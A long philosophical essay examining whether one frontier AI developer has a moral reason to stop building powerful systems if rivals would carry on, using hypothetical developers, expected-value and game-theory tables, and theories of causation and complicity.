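# Complicity and abstention when one AI developer's choice would not change the outcome of a race

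## The claim that one developer's stopping changes nothing

Several companies are competing to build AI systems more capable than any that exist today, and the heads of some of them have said that such systems could do catastrophic harm. When critics ask why they continue, these companies often reply that if one of them stopped, the others would carry on and the danger would be the same. The no-difference argument concludes from this prediction that a developer has no moral reason to stop.

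Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He also thought that if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. A month later, Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge to stop training a system if it could not guarantee proper safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

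Amodei has since changed his position on speed. In September 2026, he called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he still described stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Amodei's September essay lists the main harms people fear from these systems: humans losing control of them, criminals or terrorists using them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and serious economic disruption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that competition itself could encourage programmers to loosen restraints.

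### Developers A, B and C

In a hypothetical case, developers A, B and C are racing to build the same kind of very powerful system. A would finish first, and its system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. If A stops, B will finish four months later than A would have, with the same risk. C is further behind, and neither B nor C plans to stop.

The 10% is a stipulation, and nothing below depends on its being right for any real system. It applies only to whichever system gets there first, so the world runs the risk once. If each of the three systems instead carried its own independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 27% with all three developers in the race and 19% without A, so A's stopping would make a difference. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns that a risk that looks tolerable for a single release adds up over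 a few dozen of them. The assumption of a single finishing line is easier to defend if the race has one prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes such a race, in which the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning any AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Real AI development may not have a finishing line like that.

We must also stipulate that nobody uses the four-month delay to make B's system safer. Even then, the delay has some effect. If the catastrophe happens, everyone it kills will have lived four months longer, and if it doesn't, the system's benefits, such as new medicines, will arrive four months late. A defender of the no-difference argument has to say that these effects cancel out or are too slight to matter here. We can grant that for the sake of the case.

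The case is also about stopping for good. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that if a company pauses for a month today, its rivals gain about a month on it. If that is right, A could pause for three months and still finish before B. Nobody would take A's place in the lead during those three months, and the first dangerous system would arrive later. The estimate may not hold for long, since Rodriguez expects a company that pauses to lose far more ground once AI systems do the research themselves.

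### The argument in full

Spelled out, the no-difference argument has three premises.

1. If the developer stops, the harm is as likely and as bad as before.
2. A harm counts against an act only through the difference the act makes to it.
3. Nothing else counts against the act.

So the developer has no moral reason to stop.

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if A builds, *q* the probability if A stops, and *H* how bad the catastrophe would be. Under premise (2), the catastrophe counts against A's building with a weight of (*p* − *q*) × *H*. In the invented case *p* and *q* are both 10%, so the weight is zero however large *H* is. A's choice is then causally idle, meaning that it doesn't change how likely or how bad the harm is. Premise (3) rules out every other moral objection, so the conclusion follows. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least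 one premise.

Premise (1) is a forecast about what B and C would do if A stopped, and about how governments, investors and A's own staff would react. It could be true of one company this year and false of another the next. It requires *H* to be just as likely if A stops, not merely nearly as likely, because *H* is so large that even a small change in its probability matters. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of basing a moral verdict on products of tiny probabilities and huge numbers. A drop from 10% to 9.9% is not nearly so tiny, and it would save eight million lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Someone who says that A's stopping would make *hardly any* difference has therefore not yet asserted premise (1), and may have conceded a weighty reason to stop.

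Premise (2) is a claim of moral theory, so no facts about the AI industry could confirm or refute it. It is appealing because the point of caring about harm is presumably that there should be less of it, and a choice that leaves the amount unchanged helps no one. But it also has the uncomfortable implication that a victim's death gives a hired killer no reason to refuse the job if he knows that a second killer would do it instead.

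The remaining premise, (3), is easy to overlook because people who give the argument in conversation rarely state it. Without it, the argument shows only that one consideration, the harm, no longer applies, and others may remain. Häggström complains, for instance, that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the world's eight billion people for permission to put their lives at risk. If that complaint is fair, it does not obviously go away because a rival would have imposed the same risk, also without asking. A defender of premise (3) has to explain away every complaint of this kind.

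The conclusion is that A has no moral reason to stop, which is stronger than the claim that A's reasons to build outweigh its reasons to stop. Any reason to build, including profit, would then be enough. Few people in the industry seem to believe this when they speak at length. In the November essay, Amodei says that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But if rivals would carry on regardless and the three premises are true, discovering that AI cannot be built safely would give Anthropic no moral reason to stop. Either Amodei thinks that Anthropic's stopping would change something, or he accepts a reason to stop that does not depend on changing anything.

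All three developers can use the argument at once. A points to B, B points to A, and C points to both. Each may be right that stopping alone would change nothing, yet if all three stopped there would be no catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that dropped the old pledge, calls the situation of AI developers a "collective action problem", the standard name for this pattern. Accepting the argument can also help make its first premise true. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar point about companies that mistreat emulated human minds to keep up with competitors. If every company acts on that rationale, together they produce the competition that each gives as its excuse. A's forecast about B may still be true, but the argument implies nothing about what A, B and C should do together.

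### Three ways in which a harm can come anyway

People say "it would have happened anyway" about situations that differ in who does what, and a judgment about one does not necessarily apply to another.

In the simplest case, several causes act at once and each is enough by itself. Two friends independently text Anna in the same minute to ask what she is wearing to her surprise party. Both texts tell her about the party, though she would still have found out if either friend alone had kept quiet.

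Replacement is different because only one agent acts. Suppose a locksmith suspects that a man who wants a flat opened is not the tenant, and sends him away. An hour later, another locksmith opens the door. Had the first locksmith done the job, he alone would have let the man in, and the second would have played no part. The second locksmith matters to the no-difference argument only because he was ready to act.

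There are also contributions too small to notice. One person who cuts across a lawn does no visible damage, but a thousand people who do so leave a strip of mud. No single walker could have made the mud alone, and it forms even if nobody replaces a walker who keeps to the path. His absence leaves the lawn slightly, though perhaps not measurably, better off. The puzzle is how a great harm can consist of contributions that seem not to matter.

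Philosophers call a harm over-determined when more has been done, or is ready to be done, than is needed to cause it. In this broad sense, the harms in the cases of Anna's surprise and the opened flat are both over-determined, which is one reason people conflate the two cases. The harm in the lawn case need not be over-determined.

The AI race mostly resembles the locksmiths. If A finishes first, A's system brings the danger into the world while B is still four months from finishing. B's role is limited to what it would have done. Amodei's "nearly as fast" describes replacement with a delay, like the hour between the two locksmiths. B doesn't need to be racing in the strict sense. *Against racing to AGI* reserves the word for actors whose main goal is to get there before the others, but B can be a replacement whatever its motives, as long as it would finish.

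The fit is not perfect. If two companies have both released models that would give a terrorist all the help he needs, the danger has two sufficient sources, as with the two texts, and withdrawing one model leaves the danger in place. The lawn is a better analogy for a single customer's subscription than for anything a frontier developer does. A developer that builds the whole of a dangerous system cannot plausibly say that its contribution is too small to see, only that someone else would have made one just as large.

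### Two claims that resemble the argument

The no-difference argument is often made alongside a different one, the lesser-evil argument, which holds that a careful developer should build the system because a less careful one otherwise would. If B's system in the invented case carried a 20% risk instead, A could say that building first halves the danger. Whether or not that justifies building, premise (1) would then be false, because A's stopping would make the outcome worse. The two arguments therefore cannot both be sound about the same choice. Kaplan's remark that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" is compatible with either, but the policy that Anthropic published that month is closer to the lesser-evil argument, since it warns that a pause by one developer could lead to "a world that is less safe". Häggström lists the two separately among the things that might move the companies,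 with "if we don't do it, then someone else will" as one item and the belief within a company that humanity needs that company to get there first as another.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. If that were literally true, the question of whether A has a reason to stop would hardly arise. The no-difference argument applies to a company that could stop but doesn't see why it should.

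### Reasons, duties and blame

"Should A stop?" can be a question about *reasons* or about *duty*. A has a reason to stop if anything counts in favour of stopping, though that reason may be weak or outweighed by other considerations. A has a duty to stop if morality requires it once everything relevant has been weighed. *Blame* is judged afterwards and depends a good deal on what A's leaders knew and what they were trying to do.

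A might have a real reason to stop but no duty to, if its system would save enough lives. It might also have a duty to stop but escape most of the blame for not stopping, if its engineers had excellent but misleading evidence that the system was safe. A's reason to stop does not depend on how things turn out, so the nine cases in ten where A builds and no catastrophe follows do not show that it had no reason to stop.

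Blame also raises a difficulty specific to replacement. Suppose A builds, the catastrophe follows, and A says that B would have done the same. Nobody can blame B for a catastrophe that A caused, though one might blame B for having been so ready to do the same. If A's excuse works, then nobody seems to be to blame for the catastrophe, although A caused it, knew the risk and could have stopped. B's presence does explain why A went ahead, but Häggström remarks that an explanation for a behaviour "is not automatically an excuse for it".

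The no-difference argument is about whether a company has any moral reason to stop. If it is sound, it largely settles the questions of duty and blame too, because a company with no moral reason to stop can have no duty to stop, and it is hard to see what anyone could blame it for. The converse does not hold, since a company can have a moral reason to stop without having a duty to. Häggström holds that the leading companies are acting in a morally impermissible way, which is a claim about duty and needs a good deal of support. A critic can refute the no-difference argument with much less, by showing that A has one moral reason to stop, even one that other considerations easily outweigh.

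## Whether one developer's stop would affect the race

In the invented case, B would certainly carry on if A stopped. A real developer may have good evidence that its rivals would probably carry on, but there is still some chance that they wouldn't. Even a small chance of preventing an enormous harm can be worth a great deal, which is an obvious reply to the no-difference argument.

### Small chances of large effects

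Philosophers developed this reply for cases with far more participants than the AI race. In a 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. By the following week the bandits have scruples. Each lunch is a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit now takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover argued that a loss too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. Each bandit takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people, so he does as much harm on the second raid as on the first.

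Other harms increase only in steps, when enough people have acted. A shop doesn't order one fewer chicken each time a customer doesn't buy one, so it can seem that no single purchase affects any chicken. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers such cases especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results. The purchases seem wrong because of their combined results, yet each shopper can apparently say that her own purchase made no difference. Kagan rejects the solution of holding each of *n* shoppers responsible for 1/*n* of the suffering, because a person's share of what a group does may have no connection with what her own act changes.

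In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) quotes Kagan's solution in order to attack it. According to Kagan, there must be some number *T* such that roughly every *T*th purchase prompts the shop to order another *T* chickens. A shopper who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in *T* chance of triggering the order. Her purchase will probably change nothing, but its expected effect is (1/*T*) × *T*, or one chicken, however large *T* is. In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1981) reasoned similarly about voting, using an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. The vote's value is the average American's benefit from the better candidate's victory, multiplied by the number of Americans and divided by 100 million, minus the burden of voting. As there were more than 200 million Americans, the vote was worth over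 twice the average person's benefit before the subtraction.

Budolfson objects that people often know roughly how close the count is to a threshold. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour to burn. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time, so crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts. Kagan's reasoning would give each buyer about a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing it, and an expected effect of one extra shirt. But a buyer who knows Richard's sales record knows that her purchase is almost certainly not number 18,001. Her chance is therefore far below 1 in 5,000, and the expected effect of her purchase is close to zero. Budolfson thinks the meat trade has enough slack for something similar to be true there.

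Norcross, who made the same argument as Kagan, replies that such attacks fail and that quite different estimates of the chances could still justify giving up meat. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Julia Nefsky remains sceptical of the whole appeal to expected value. We needn't settle who is right about chickens to apply the lesson of the T-shirts to the AI race. If a person knows that she is far from a threshold, the average effect of everyone's abstaining is a poor guide to the effect of her own.

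A developer knows a good deal about whether its own stop would affect the race. If A, B and C all stopped, the risk would fall from 10% to zero, an average of about 3.3 percentage points per developer, or some 267 million expected lives among eight billion people. A would be wrong to credit its own stop with that figure, because the risk reaches zero only when the last of the three stops, and A has been told that B and C have no plans to stop. A is in much the same position as a customer who has read Richard's accounts.

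The AI race resembles the consumer case only in part. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if slack in a supply chain gives one consumer no reason to change her habits, it may also give a group of consumers no reason to change theirs, as long as the group is too small to use up the slack. In the AI race, the group is only three companies, and if all of them stopped, the danger would be gone. The slack also consists largely of B's determination to go on, which A cannot learn from sales records.

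Budolfson also points out that factory farmers could deliberately breed and waste extra animals so that no single purchase ever affected how many suffer. On a purely consequentialist view, behaving even worse than they do now would make it unobjectionable to buy their products. B could similarly buy enough spare computing power to take over A's work the day A stopped. If the no-difference argument were sound, B's preparations would remove A's moral reason to stop. That is hard to believe, but the problem lies in premises (2) and (3), since B's preparations would help make premise (1) true.

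### An illustrative calculation

Suppose A's stop would most likely change nothing but has a small chance of helping and a small chance of doing harm. To use made-up numbers, there is a 5% chance that the stop slows A's rivals and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and a 10% chance that the lead passes to a less careful firm, which raises the risk to 12%. In the remaining 85% of cases, the risk stays at 10%.

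| What follows A's stop | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Effect on overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals slow down | 5% | 5% | −0.25 points |
| A less careful firm takes the lead | 10% | 12% | +0.20 points |
| No change | 85% | 10% | 0 |
| Overall | 100% | 9.95% | −0.05 points |

A's stopping would lower the overall probability of catastrophe by a twentieth of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that means about four million fewer expected deaths. Few companies have faced a choice with so many lives at stake, yet A's leaders could truthfully say that stopping would probably make no difference.

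If the chance that a less careful firm takes the lead is 15% rather than 10%, the harmful possibility adds 0.30 points, and A's stopping raises expected deaths by four million. The two effects cancel out if that chance is 12.5%, or if the chance that rivals slow down is 4% rather than 5%, with everything else as in the table. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a percentage point, and the people at A who would make the estimates have a large financial stake in the answer.

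So a choice can be very nearly idle and still have enormous stakes, without anyone knowing whether it would do good or harm. This counts against premise (1), which is true only if the effects cancel out exactly. It gives less support to the case for A stopping, because an argument that stopping would make *some* difference does not show that the difference would be for the better. A critic who relies on expected consequences has to defend the 5% as well as the 10%, and the 5% depends mainly on what the other developers want.

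### Whether the others want to race

Early writing on the subject assumed that most developers would like to be more careful than competition lets them be. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described safety as a collective action problem for the industry. It drew the idea of a race to the bottom from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In such a race, one company cuts its spending on safety to go faster. Its rivals then expect to finish lower, so they cut theirs to catch up. Each company ends up in about the same position relative to its rivals, but with a more dangerous system.

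The standard model of such a situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell in the table below lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by stopping. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped.

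An assurance game, or stag hunt, looks similar but works differently. Here each player would rather stop if the other does.

| Assurance game | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sets of payoffs come from *Against racing to AGI*, where the players are mainly rival states pursuing their own interests and only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. The prisoner's dilemma represents what advocates of racing believe. The paper turns it into an assurance game by changing three payoffs. It lowers the value of racing together from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research and raises other dangers, including nuclear war. It lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader may not dominate rivals who can steal its model or sabotage its data centres. It raises the value of stopping together from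 3 to 5, arguing that international cooperation is feasible and would have benefits of its own.

After the first two changes, racing alone and stopping together are both worth 3, so racing is still never worse than stopping, and it is better if the other side races. Only the last change, the value placed on cooperation, makes each side prefer to stop if the other does. Someone who doubts that the cooperation would happen has no reason to accept the final table.

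Whether premise (1) holds depends on which game A is in, because a company as prominent as A would stop in public and B would choose afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, B sees that A has stopped and races, since 4 is better than 3. In the assurance game, B stops too, since 5 is better than 3, so A's stopping could end the race and premise (1) is badly wrong. Even if B could not see A's choice in the assurance game, stopping would be the better bet for A if the chance that B stops were above one in three. That threshold takes the numbers at face value, which the paper advises against.

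In an assurance game, B might still race if it expected A to cheat, or if it wrongly thought it was in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* addresses mistakes of this kind, arguing that a country that races may convince its rivals that they have to race too, and that holding back makes rivals less likely to race. It takes no position on what to do about an opponent certain to race regardless, on the grounds that no real opponent is like that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise says that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If these papers are right, the B in the invented case doesn't exist, at least among states.

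How dangerous the system is also affects which game the players are in. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes two players who each own ten units of goods and can each pay one unit to build. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Grace then adds a 50% chance that if anyone builds, both players lose everything. A player's expected payoff is then −1 if it builds alone, −6 if both build, −10 if only the other builds, and 0 if neither does. Each player does best by copying the other, so this is an assurance game. By the same arithmetic, building is better whatever the other player does if the risk is below 45%, and never better if the risk is above 90%.

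Grace's simple model assigns the same loss, ten units, to losing everything to a rival and to the end of the world. On that assumption, a 10% risk would seem to put A and B in a classic arms race. If the end of the world is more than eight times as bad as losing everything to a rival, the same risk is enough for an assurance game. Grace says she made the numbers up, but the example still shows that two companies with identical prospects could be playing different games because one cares more about catastrophe than the other.

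Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, does not see the race as a coordination problem. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that too many of the players don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He suspects that some would happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in exchange for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. If Anthropic withdrew, he thinks, they would be delighted to have one fewer competitor. He grants that if everyone secretly wanted to slow down, racing would be wrong in the way littering is. But he sees little or no correlation between his own choice to leave the race and anyone else's.

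Karnofsky describes a different game from those in the two tables. In both tables, B would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced, but Karnofsky's B prefers the race. A therefore cannot win B over by promising to stop too, and A's example gives B no reason to follow. Askell and colleagues had written that they believed many companies would prefer safer development, but Karnofsky denies that many would.

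He is not disinterested, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who has a large financial stake in the company, but he may still be right about the others. His forecast is also more moderate than premise (1). He expects that if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, progress would slow slightly, but the overall effect would be bad. Anyone who thinks the effect would be bad should say that A has a moral reason to continue. And even if he is right about what B wants, how fast B can go doesn't depend only on what it wants.

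### How a stop could reach the other developers

A's stop would change the pressure on B. Askell and colleagues report, from research on long-running technology races, that the wider the leader's margin, the less it gains by trading safety for speed. If A leaves and C is more than four months behind B, B has a larger lead than A ever had and could use part of it for testing. Wiblin put roughly this possibility to Karnofsky, who replied that most of the slowdown would come from having fewer people working on AI capabilities. A company that doesn't believe in the danger would use extra time mainly to get further ahead.

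The delay could be shorter if staff and investors move to the remaining companies. Karnofsky expects those companies to take up all the money and a lot of the talent that a departing developer frees up. If A's best engineers join B, then B might finish less than four months after A would have. But A could keep its researchers and have them work on safety. In a second model by Grace, this is the best policy even against an opponent who spends nothing on safety.

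In Grace's model, an unsafe system has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your opponent is also somewhat more likely than you to use a victory badly. If you devote all your effort to safety, your chance of finishing first drops from 50% to zero, but half the value of your safety work carries over to your opponent. This is still the best choice, because a safer victory for your opponent is better than an unsafe one for you. Grace admits that her models are flawed in many ways, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that half the value carries over. A company that plans to stop for this reason should find out whether its rivals would use its research.

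Rivals would also have less to copy. Companies can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and they can save money by adopting methods that others have shown to work. Askell and colleagues listed this kind of free-riding among the advantages of coming second. If B is four months behind partly because it follows A, it may slow down once A stops.

The most careful attempt to measure such dependence is about countries. In late 2026, while the industry was arguing about whether anyone should pause alone, the newsletter ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if American developers slowed down. It estimated that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the Americans, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. It calls this close following "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding just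 behind another.

The first figure is based on work by the research group Epoch, which found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. For the second, ChinaTalk relies largely on the think tank IFP. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. IFP calculates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It estimates, partly from distillation experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

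Both figures are rough. Epoch uses model release dates, and ChinaTalk's writer would add two months to the American lead because American companies often delay releasing their best models. IFP had little evidence about distillation, and other estimates vary. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of drafting is larger than IFP's figure, since spies, published research and cheap second-hand training data also help. But distillation may be getting harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them.

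The estimate also does not apply directly to A, because in ChinaTalk's scenario American developers slow down together. If A stops alone, a follower that used to copy A can copy B instead. The best model available to copy would then appear four months later, so the follower would lose about four months at most. B, however, would have nobody left to copy. If it depended on A as much as Chinese developers seem to depend on American ones, its four-month lag would grow to about eight. It probably depends less, since a company that close behind is likely to have comparable computing power. B would also be slowed only after it had caught up with whatever A last released or published.

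Finally, a stop would be public, and people who discuss AI risk on internet forums have argued about what would follow if Anthropic closed down. Some think the other companies would carry on much as before. Others point out that hardly any company has ever shut a multibillion-dollar business on ethical grounds, let alone because it might kill everyone. They expect the news to frighten people who had never taken the danger seriously, including engineers at the other companies and their friends.

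The more optimistic side also doubts that the followers would advance quickly without the leaders. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, many other companies had already been toying with the same idea, but they invested heavily in it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. If the leaders discover what works, removing even one of them could slow the industry considerably. However, a machine-learning researcher who left the field on principle about ten years ago says they have no idea whether leaving slowed anything down. One researcher's departure is a poor guide to the effect of a whole company's, but there is no better precedent because no leading developer has yet closed on principle.

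Karnofsky's argument doesn't rule out this possibility. He may be right that the heads of the rival companies would celebrate, but a public shock could still affect those companies through people who don't share their leaders' hopes, such as legislators and junior staff. For example, a law that B's managers had opposed could slow B down. Nobody knows how likely that is, but a 5% chance does not look absurd, and in the calculation above, 5% was enough to outweigh a 10% chance of making things worse.

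All of these effects depend on how A stops. If it sells its chips to B, publishes its half-finished model, lets its researchers go and announces only a change of strategy, B gets most of what it needs to go faster, and the public doesn't learn why A stopped. If A instead keeps the model unreleased, keeps its researchers employed on safety and shows legislators the test results that alarmed it, B gets much less help and more people have a reason to slow B down. The no-difference argument works only if premise (1) is true of every way A could stop, because if even one would lower the risk, A has a reason to stop that way.

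## Causing or aiding a harm without making a difference to it

Suppose premise (1) is true after all. B and C will carry on whatever A does, and A cannot make the catastrophe any less likely by stopping, however it stops. The no-difference argument then depends on premise (2), that a harm counts against an act only through the difference the act makes to it. One objection to this premise is that people can cause a harm without making any difference to it.

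### Causes that were not necessary

We usually identify a cause by asking what would have happened without it. If James throws a rock that kills Chen, and Chen would otherwise have lived, James caused his death. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, changes the case so that this method fails. Ten thousand strangers, acting independently, each throw a rock at Chen. All the rocks hit him at once, and any ten would have killed him. Together the strangers killed Chen, but no single rock was necessary, so by the usual method none of them caused his death.

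Legal theorists have a better test for such cases. Under the NESS test, something is a cause if it is a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et of conditions that all actually held. The set can leave out other conditions that held. Suppose two fires, one from the north and one from the south, reach a cabin at the same moment, and either alone would have burned it down. The north fire, the dry timber and the absence of anyone with a hose are together enough to burn the cabin. Without the north fire, the rest of that set isn't enough, because the set leaves out the south fire. The north fire is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the south fire.

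Katz also applies the test to a measure that needs three votes and gets four. He says that each vote is a necessary part of the set of all four, but this is a mistake, since the other three would have been enough. Each vote still passes the test, because it is necessary to a set made up of itself and only two of the others. Katz claims only that this theory of causation fits what we want to say about the rocks, not that it is the correct one.

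Developers in an AI race finish at different times, like two fires that reach a cabin hours apart. Suppose the north fire burns the cabin down at noon and the south fire arrives at four. A set of conditions that includes the south fire is enough to burn the cabin only if it also includes a cabin still standing at four. There wasn't one, so only the north fire is a cause. Similarly, if A finishes first and a catastrophe follows, A's decision to build is a cause because it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions, including whatever was wrong with A's system, that was enough for the catastrophe. B's project would have been enough only if the world had still been intact when B finished. B therefore did not cause the catastrophe, though it might well have caused one four months later.

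If the 10% risk reflects our ignorance of hidden flaws in the system, the test works as it stands. If the outcome is a matter of real chance, no set of conditions guarantees the catastrophe, and we would have to consider the conditions that made it possible instead. Those would still include A's decision but not B's.

### Pressure from the companies that lose

B and C may nevertheless have influenced A. Suppose A's directors would have spent two more years on testing without competition, and either rival alone was enough to make them hurry. Then B's racing and C's racing each pass the NESS test as a cause of A's haste, just as each fire did when the two arrived together. If the haste led to the catastrophe, B and C are among its more distant causes. But if A would have built just as fast without rivals, their pressure did not cause its haste, whatever A's directors said about it at the time.

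The fact that A's directors chose freely does not seem to rule out B as a cause of their choice. If a baker puts sawdust in his bread to compete with a cheaper bakery across the street, the cheaper bakery seems to be part of the reason he did it, though he remains fully responsible for the sawdust. Likewise, a developer that says its rivals forced it to act may be right that they are causes too, but that does not make the developer any less of one.

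### Acts that belong to a harmful set

In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit attacked premise (2) by considering what people do together. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter leaves him worse off than he would have been otherwise, and Parfit accepted that in this sense neither harms him, though together they do. He claimed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. The projects of A, B and C look like such a set, since there would be no catastrophe if all three companies stopped.

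Deciding which acts belong to a set is difficult. If the two shooters and a passer-by who sneezed had all acted differently, the harm would not have occurred, but we don't want to say that the passer-by helped to kill anyone. Parfit's solution was to pick the smallest group such that the harm would not have occurred if all its members had acted differently, which excludes the passer-by. In the invented case, that group is A, B and C, because any one of them could bring about the danger by carrying on.

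Now suppose that A is racing reluctantly and would stop if B and C both did. The smallest group then consists of B and C alone, since their stopping would have been enough to stop A. So the group that did the harm includes two companies that never finished but excludes A, whose system caused the catastrophe, and this is hard to believe.

Wieland (2021), in *Participation and Degrees*, mentions other criteria. One counts an act as part of the set if it is necessary to *some* set sufficient for the harm. This is close to the NESS test, so it includes A but not B. Wieland prefers to count any act that adds to the quantity that does the damage, such as the force on a boulder that thousands of people are pushing towards a town. He also argues that the reason not to join in is stronger the more likely the group is to do harm, so it is strongest when the harm is certain. If he is right, the determination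 of A's rivals does not weaken A's reason to stop.

But Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) shows that Wieland's criterion includes too much. In her example, two villains open the locks of a canal to drown a man who can't swim. You get into the water to rescue him, and your body raises the level by an amount far too small to matter. Because you have added to the rise in water that is drowning him, Wieland's criterion implies that you are taking part in the drowning and have some reason to stay on the bank. Nefsky thinks this is plainly false. In her view, a contribution matters in such cases only if it can do something towards bringing about the outcome.

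### Helping while the outcome is open

Nefsky also argues that an act can do something towards an outcome without making a difference to it. Her main example comes from Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and ten thousand other people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart. The driver will share the water equally among the men, so each pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, too little for him to feel. Still, pouring in a pint seems to be a step towards relieving the men's thirst. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, says that voters sometimes think of their votes in the same way, as real progress towards a candidate's victory, without supposing that any one vote will decide it.

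Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, spells out the conditions that Nefsky sets for helping. At the moment when you pour in your pint:

1. it must be possible that the men's thirst will go unrelieved, at least partly because too few people gave water; and
2. it must be possible that their thirst will be relieved, at least partly because enough people did.

If either condition fails, your pint is superfluous, but it can still be a cause. In Asker's example, the passengers of a sinking ship bail it out with buckets, although infallible pumps would have started just before it was too late. Their bailing saves the ship, but by Nefsky's standard no bucketful helps, because the ship was never going to sink.

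For A, the relevant good outcome is that nobody builds the dangerous system. If B and C are certain to carry on, that outcome is impossible, so the second condition fails and A's stopping cannot help. If they might stop, the outcome is possible, but premise (1) is false and A has an ordinary reason to stop, based on expected consequences, without needing Nefsky's theory. For example, if there is a 5% chance that B and C will both stop regardless of what A does, A's stopping would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%.

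The idea that an act can help without making a difference is more plausible for slower changes. If engineers, investors and legislators gradually came to regard building such systems as unacceptable, A's stopping might be one of thousands of acts that together brought this about, though no single act was decisive. Even then, A's stopping could have helped only if the change was possible when A stopped.

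Nefsky doesn't conclude that there is never a reason to avoid causing a harm that is bound to happen. She treats that as a separate problem and illustrates it with Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist offered a job in chemical weapons research that someone else will take if he refuses. Given premise (1), A is in George's position, so the pint of water is the wrong comparison.

### Making an outcome more secure

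Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, think that A could have a reason based on outcomes even if its rivals' minds are made up. In one of their cases, you, Vanessa and Walter keep boats on a lake whose ecosystem will collapse if two or more of you use a cheap, toxic paint. All three of you use it. If you had chosen the safer paint, the lake would still have died, but only one more person would have had to switch to save it, instead of two. They conclude that you had a reason to use the safer paint.

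In their terms, your choice affects how *secure* an outcome is. An outcome that occurs is more secure the further we are from the nearest relevant possibility in which it doesn't. An outcome that doesn't occur is more secure the closer we are to the nearest relevant possibility in which it does. You have a reason to do one thing rather than another if that would make some better outcome more secure and some worse outcome less secure. This account gives A a reason to stop racing. While all three developers are racing, all three would have to choose differently for nobody to build the system, but once A has stopped, only two would. It is enough on this account that B and C have the option of stopping, whereas Nefsky's requires a real prospect that they will.

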